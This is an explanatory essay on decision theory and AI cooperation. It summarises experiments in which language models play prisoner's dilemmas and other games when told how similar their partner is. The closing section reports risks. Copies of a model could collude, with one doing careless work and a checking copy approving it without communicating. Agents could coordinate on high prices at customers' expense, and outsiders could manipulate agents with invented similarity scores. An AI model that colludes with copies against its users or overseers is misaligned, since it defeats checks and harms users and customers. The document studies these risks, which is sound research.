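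Another experiment could keep the same human partner and change only how his move is chosen. In one condition he would choose for himself, and in the other a lottery with the same overall chance of cooperation would choose for him. He would receive the money either way. A player who cares only about payoffs, her own and his, has the same reason to cooperate in both conditions, but an evidential reasoner has no reason to cooperate when the lottery decides. The experimenters could also ask players to work through both of his possible moves before choosing, to rule out incomplete thinking.

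## Experiments with language models told how alike they are

Experimenters can tell a language model, the kind of text-producing program behind chatbots, exactly how similar it is to its partner, and can give it the same choice ten times without it remembering. They can't do either with a person. How similar models coordinate also matters in practice, because people now use them as agents to shop, bid and negotiate. Most users pick one of the few best models, so two agents that meet may well run on the same one. They are rarely exact copies, since their instructions may differ, but even models from different companies can behave alike because they learned from much of the same text.

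### One number in place of the full text

Programs that read each other's text can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but few real programs are open to inspection. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies programs that receive only a number measuring how different they are from each other. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than a threshold. That number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

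If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose you lower yours to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so your program defects when its random amount is above 0.8, which is 20% of the time. The other program defects when its random amount is above 0.9, which is 10% of the time. You gain 1 when your program defects and lose 3 when the other does, so on average you gain 0.2 and lose 0.3. Since raising your threshold does not help either, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

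There are other equilibria. If both players choose 0.5, the programs cooperate half the time, and if both choose zero or less, they never cooperate. Learning programs do not easily find the best equilibrium. When two of them started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting. Programs that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

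A causal theorist can accept all of this, because submitting a less cooperative program changes the number that the other program receives and so causes more defection. That influence disappears if somebody else fixes the number and announces it before the players choose. CDT then recommends defecting whatever the number is, while EDT can recommend cooperating if the number indicates that the players are similar enough.

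### Nine models and a stated score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein gave their identical programs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector whose partner gets nothing. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and that the other agent saw this figure too. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers at each step.

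| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the similarity is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two moves throughout, cooperating a little more as the score rises |

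When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, seems to be erratic rather than generous. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one move was dominant but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they learned only that somebody had computed a similarity score, not what the score was. When the prompt expressed each score as a difference, such as "30% different" instead of "70% similar", Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero, but Gemini's behaviour barely changed.

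In a game with two drivers heading for each other, most models usually gave way with or without a similarity score. But when the score was zero, Gemma always drove straight on. The stated reason was that a completely different driver would not make the same move. Two copies of Gemma that both received this score would therefore crash.

Kundu and colleagues chose the models partly to keep costs down and mostly ran them on a low reasoning setting, so more capable systems may behave differently. A model's successor may also behave differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on repeated games, in which players can reward and punish each other. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. From one generation to the next, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among small OpenAI models and rose from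 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's.

### An equilibrium for similar players

Kundu and colleagues propose a solution concept that captures how many of the models reasoned. Suppose both players use the same strategy, s, and you consider switching to another, s′. Let b be the probability that the other player switches with you. If he does not, he keeps to s. (This b has nothing to do with the benefit b in the rule d × b > c.) The shared strategy is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if, for every alternative s′,

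u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s)

where u(x, y) is your payoff when you play x and the other player plays y. If b is 0, he never switches with you, and the condition is the one for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, he always does, as an exact copy would, and the players must choose whatever is best for them when both do the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma that the models played, mutual defection pays 1. If you switch to cooperating, you get 2 with probability b and otherwise nothing, for an expected 2b. Mutual cooperation pays 2. If you switch to defecting, you can expect 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b. Mutual defection is therefore stable only if b is at most 1/2, and mutual cooperation only if b is at least 1/2.

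Changing the payoffs tested this calculation. If mutual cooperation pays 5 and a lone defector gets 6, the threshold falls to 1/5, and if the payoffs are 10 and 11, it falls to 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at much lower scores in these games, and almost always once the score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 1/2, made no real difference. With more reasoning effort, Gemini followed the theory more closely, switching sharply from defection to cooperation at around 50%.

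#### What b adds to d

The dependence d is the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, minus the probability that he cooperates if you don't. The probability b determines both of these probabilities, not just their difference, if we assume that a player who doesn't switch with you keeps his original choice. If you both start from defection, he cooperates with probability b when you do and never when you don't. If you both start from cooperation, he always cooperates when you do, and with probability 1 − b when you don't. The difference is b in either case, so in the game above the rule is the same as EDT's, that d must exceed 1/2.

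The starting point matters more when what a player gives up by cooperating depends on what the other player does. Suppose a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Mutual defection is stable only if b is at most 1/4, and mutual cooperation only if b is at least 2/3. Between those values, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with a probability of cooperating that rises with b. The concept also cannot represent partners who tend to do the opposite of what you do, because b cannot be negative, whereas d can.

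A stated similarity of 60% could mean that the two agents make the same choice 60% of the time whichever move you make, rather than that b is 0.6. Then d is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the threshold is 75%, as it was for Soares and Fallenstein's programs. Some of the models' written calculations follow this reading. In one answer at a similarity of 80%, Claude valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3). At 60%, Gemini instead assumed that an agent which did not copy its choice would choose independently, which put the threshold at 50%. Since models use both readings, it is not surprising that full cooperation starts at different scores.

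#### More than two players

With n players, the others all switch with you with probability bⁿ⁻¹, if each does so independently. When they don't all switch, your payoff can fall short by at most R, the difference between your best and worst possible payoffs in the game. It follows that, in any equilibrium, each player gets at least

best shared payoff − R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

where the best shared payoff is the most that each can get if all do the same. In the experiment's public goods game, three players each have one unit, and every unit that a player contributes is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the three. Payoffs run from 0.5 to 2, and everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute. If b is 0.9, an equilibrium must pay each player at least 1.5 − 1.5 × 0.19, or about 1.22.

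The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. With ten players and the same b, it is only about 0.15, less than the 1 that each gets if nobody contributes. But the bound has to cover every possible game, and in this one it is far too pessimistic. A contribution costs you 1 and returns 1.5/n to you for every player who contributes, so contributing is worthwhile when

(1.5/n) × (1 + (n − 1) × b) > 1

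For three players, b must exceed 1/2, as in the two-player dilemma, and for ten players it must exceed about 0.63.

The models did much worse in the three-player game. Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%, but Claude never contributed, and DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time at any similarity level. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a similarity of 50%, both of the other players join you only 25% of the time. That may have led the models to contribute less, but according to the theory it should not matter, because each contribution helps by the same amount whether or not the third player contributes.

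A b-similarity equilibrium does not always exist. In another of the games, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and the one who charges less takes customers from the other. This game has no such equilibrium for any b between 2/5 and 1/2. If both sellers charge $2, either would gain by raising its price to $5, because the other might do the same. If both charge the same higher price, either would gain by undercutting it.

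### What the models write and what they do

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Kundu and colleagues had another language model check this text for 17 kinds of justification. Throughout, the models often cited their own payoff and rarely the players' total payoff. They used arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality more often as the stated similarity rose, in up to 96% of the texts. The models therefore appear to have cooperated because they calculated that it would increase their own payoffs, not out of kindness.

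This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same written argument can precede either choice. At a similarity of 50%, where the two moves are equally good, Kimi worked out in two answers that they were tied, but cooperated in one and defected in the other because defection dominates. A model's text may also be a poor guide to the computation that produced its answer, just as people's explanations of their choices may be.

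Similarity can also be used to argue for defecting. In one answer at a similarity of 100%, Claude reasoned that defecting is dominant, that an agent which reasons identically will notice this too, and that both will therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini gave much the same argument. Both used the similarity to predict the other agent's move, as a causal theorist can, without treating the prediction as depending on their own choice. Lewis would have accepted this argument. But Claude's drop to zero cooperation does not look like a settled commitment to CDT, because in the next experiment, where the prompt named a test on which the similarity score was supposedly based, Claude's cooperation kept rising with the score.

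### Scores that carry no information

That experiment varied the supposed source of the score for five of the models. The sources included moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and expert-level exam questions. Others were sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process generated and assigned to each agent. The prompt explained this and asked the models to think hard about how much the test mattered for their decision.

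A match between two sequences of coin tosses is no evidence of how either agent will choose, so d is zero and both theories recommend defecting. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the random score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, though they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected, as it always did. It also made little difference which informative source the scores came from. Answers to moral dilemmas produced about as much cooperation as answers to questions about Newcomb's problem, which ought to be more relevant.

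Kundu and colleagues also computed real similarity scores from the models' answers to four of the tests. On three of them, every pair of models scored between 62% and 99%. On the fourth, the expert exam, the models' answers seldom agreed. But when a model read another's exam answers and reasoning, it usually estimated that the two were very similar.

These scores are poor evidence of how a partner will play. GPT-5.4 mini scored as highly similar to models that readily cooperate, although it never cooperated in the dilemma. A model that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of such a score will get nothing.

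### Compared with contracts and mediators

A similarity score is attractive because it needs no court, third party or future meetings. Tewolde and colleagues tested four arrangements that do need such things, using six models and four games, including the same prisoner's dilemma. Under *contracts*, the players vote on a scheme of payments to each other based on their moves, and the scheme takes effect if they accept it. Under *mediation*, a player can let a third party move for her, and it might cooperate only if the other player has also handed over his move. This mediator is more powerful than Aumann's, who can only make recommendations, because a player who has handed over her move can no longer defect. Under *repetition*, the same players meet repeatedly. Under *reputation*, they meet new partners whose record they can see.

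The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved. Zero means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The lower rows give the results for real similarity scores, which the experimenters tested only in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Arrangement | Average of four games | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% |
| Reputation | 32% | 41% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% |
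| Mediation | 70% | 83% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% |
| Similarity on moral dilemmas | | 73% |
| Similarity on a personality test | | 71% |
| Similarity on Newcomb questions | | 43% |
| Similarity on an expert exam | | 2% |

Kundu and colleagues rank the scores based on morality and personality second, just above mediation. But they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma alone with averages over four games, and the dilemma was the easiest of the four for the models. In the dilemma alone, these scores come fourth, behind both mediation and repetition. Their average over several games would probably be lower still, because most models did badly in the public goods game. The two studies also used different sets of models, so small differences in the table mean little.

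When the models estimated the similarity themselves, they achieved between 40% and 80% of the possible gain, depending on the test and on what they had read. With these payoffs, that percentage is also the share of choices that were cooperative. If GPT-5.4 mini defected every time, at least a fifth of all choices were defections, so the five models could achieve at most 80%. They would reach that maximum if the other four always cooperated. Counting games against copies of themselves, those four would then average a payoff of 1.6 each, while GPT-5.4 mini would average 2.6.

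That difference matters if users switch to whichever model earns them most. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated such a shift, contracts, mediation and repetition produced nearly full cooperation, because models that used them well earned more. A similarity score that does not reveal defectors would have the opposite effect, because models that ignored it would earn more.

### Shared identity and shared reasoning

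Running on the same model is neither necessary nor sufficient for two agents to reach the same conclusion. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) separated the effects of these two factors by telling agents whether their partner would reach the same conclusion as they did. Kundu and colleagues report that cooperation in that study depended on expecting shared reasoning, not on sharing a model. An evidential theorist should behave this way, because her partner's identity matters to her only as evidence of what he will choose. Agents loyal to their own kind would instead cooperate according to whether they shared a model, whatever reasoning they expected.

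Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compiled multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some test *capability* and have a correct answer. One is whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. She has a reason to if she would take one box when she couldn't see inside but both when she could. Others, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, test *attitude*.

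More capable models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that the AI company Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The correlation does not show that EDT is correct, because models learn from human writing and from further training by their developers, and either could push more capable models toward EDT without making their answers better justified.

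Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites experiments in which stronger reasoning made models less cooperative as a reason for studying contracts and mediators. Both those results and the trend described above are compatible with evidential reasoning. A model that knows nothing about its partner may have little reason to treat its own choice as evidence of its partner's, and EDT then recommends defecting, just as CDT does. The attitude question removes that doubt by specifying that the partner is an exact copy. However, a model that favours cooperation when answering such a question may still defect when it plays for points.

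### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a general theory of learning, rather than a stated score, to explain why an agent should expect others to resemble it. Standard theories describe an agent that predicts how the world will respond to its actions but treats those actions as coming from outside the world. An *embedded* agent regards itself as part of the world and predicts its own actions too. It is uncertain about its own workings, so each choice it considers can give it evidence about agents that work similarly. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it expects the copy to cooperate if it does, so it cooperates.

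Such an agent starts by assigning higher probabilities to worlds that are simpler to describe. A world that contains the same program twice has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, because the second copy can be described by a brief instruction to repeat the first. So the agent expects some likeness before it has observed anyone. This partly explains where the dependence between strangers could come from, but only for agents that start out favoring simple worlds.

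Meulemans and colleagues prove that, if the true world is among those an embedded agent considers possible, its behaviour comes close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The reasoning is evidential, so a causal theorist will again object to the step from prediction to choice. The argument for cooperating also weakens as the agent learns more about itself, as in the tickle defence.

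Language models somewhat resemble these agents, since they predict their own actions and what they will observe in the same way. A later study, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents built on such models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The agents inferred how alike they were from records of earlier play, either against each other or against the same scripted opponents, and received no similarity score.

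Seeing records of their play against each other also gives two agents ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as returning a favour. Records of play against scripted opponents make a cleaner test because the two agents have no favours to return. These records are also better evidence of how alike the agents are than a score based on coin tosses, since they show what each agent does in a game.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

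In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's points could stand for its user's money, so both users gain if their agents cooperate, but outsiders may not. In the game with two sellers, the sellers "cooperate" by both charging $5 instead of $2, which would mean overcharging customers if the sellers were real. Gemini and DeepSeek moved toward the high price as the stated similarity rose, though DeepSeek mostly abandoned it at 100%.

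Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could also collude against their own users. Suppose a company has one copy of a model do a job and another check it, and both would rather finish quickly. If the first does the job carelessly and the second approves it without a careful check, both finish quickly and the company gets bad work. Keeping the copies from communicating would not be enough to prevent this, because each can infer from its own choice what the other will probably do.

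Outsiders could exploit the same tendency by inventing a high similarity score to get an agent to cooperate, since several models respond to scores that measure nothing. Models that examined the source of a score more critically would be harder to deceive this way, but not necessarily less prone to collusion, because two copies of the same model often have good reason to believe they are alike.
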